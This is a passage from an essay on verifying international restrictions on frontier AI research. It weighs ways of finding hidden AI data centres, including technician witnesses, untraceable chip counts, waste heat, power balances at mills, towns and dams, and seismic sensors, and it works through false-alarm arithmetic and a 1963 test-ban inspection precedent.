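Human sources have an advantage because large clusters need frequent repairs. Teague and colleagues cite a Meta training run in which 16,384 H100 chips suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, 200,000 chips would suffer about 95 interruptions a day. Automation can deal with many of these, but others need a technician to replace a part or reconnect a cable. Those technicians know they are working on AI chips, whereas few of the prisoners who dug the tunnels at Krasnoyarsk-26 can have known what the site was for.

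*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes anonymous reporting channels for people who know of secret AI projects, and financial intelligence to detect unusual hiring or chip rentals. Chip records can also put an upper limit on the size of a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million of the 20.2 million AI chips made so far may be impossible to trace to an owner. If these were all H100s in one place, they would need about 1,200 megawatts, as much as the largest campuses today. Heat and power would be more useful for detecting one site of that size than a hundred smaller ones.

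Once other evidence points to a particular hillside, seismic sensors may help confirm the site. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that these sensors can detect underground fans and compressors, but only from nearby, and that damping could defeat them. Fans in a mine would vibrate too, so final proof would still require inspecting the equipment.

### False alarms and missed cases

A declared heat user can cause both false alarms and missed detections. An inspector might become suspicious because a paper mill releases more heat than expected, when the mill has only added a machine. Or the inspector might attribute all the heat to the mill when some of it comes from inside the hill. At Halden, the mill's electricity and wood fuel supplied about 165 megawatts on average, and the reactor's 18 megawatts equaled 11 percent of that. To notice the reactor's heat, an inspector would have needed to know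 the mill's energy use to better than about 10 percent.

A hidden data center would be harder to detect this way than a hidden reactor. A reactor adds heat that did not come in as electricity or ordinary fuel, so the mill would release more energy than it bought. If a data center drew its electricity through the mill's meter, the energy the mill bought would still match the energy it released. The inspector would have to notice that the mill used more electricity per tonne of paper than similar mills, and ask why.

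A town like Zheleznogorsk could use about 300 megawatts of heat in January but only 40 in July, so a 250-megawatt data center that heated the town would have to send about 210 megawatts elsewhere in summer. An inspector who checked only in winter could miss this excess heat. The data center's water would probably be too cool for the town's radiators without large heat pumps, which an inspector could also look for.

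Dams are a more serious confounder for data centers than they were for reactors. They keep rivers open in winter, and a hydropower station also has a good reason to have tunnels, a large intake and heavy power lines. The inspector would need to check how much electricity the station should be sending out:

power = efficiency × density × gravity × flow × height of fall

A hydroelectric station with 1,000 cubic metres of water per second falling 100 metres produces about 880 megawatts at 90 percent efficiency. If 250 megawatts of that never reached the grid or a declared customer, the gap would be hard to explain as a measurement error. The same gap would be easier to miss at a station several times larger.

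Combining evidence reduces false alarms only if the signals do not share a cause. Suppose a heat survey covers one hidden site and 2,000 ordinary outfalls, and flags 90 percent of hidden sites and 1 percent of ordinary outfalls. It would raise about 20 false alarms, so each alarm would have only a 4 percent chance of being real. A second, independent test with the same accuracy would raise this to 80 percent for sites flagged by both.

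Factories that use a lot of power also release a lot of heat, however, so electricity use and heat are not independent signs. If half of the 20 false alarms came from such factories, checking the power supply would leave 10 of them, and the chance that a remaining alarm was real would rise only to about 7 percent. Missing chips or a credible witness would raise that chance much more, because a paper mill is no more likely than any other place to be linked to either.

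Some ambiguous sites would remain, and governments would have to decide how many to visit. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a similar problem in the nuclear test ban negotiations of early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Seven visits would cover only about a third of the alarms from the heat survey above.
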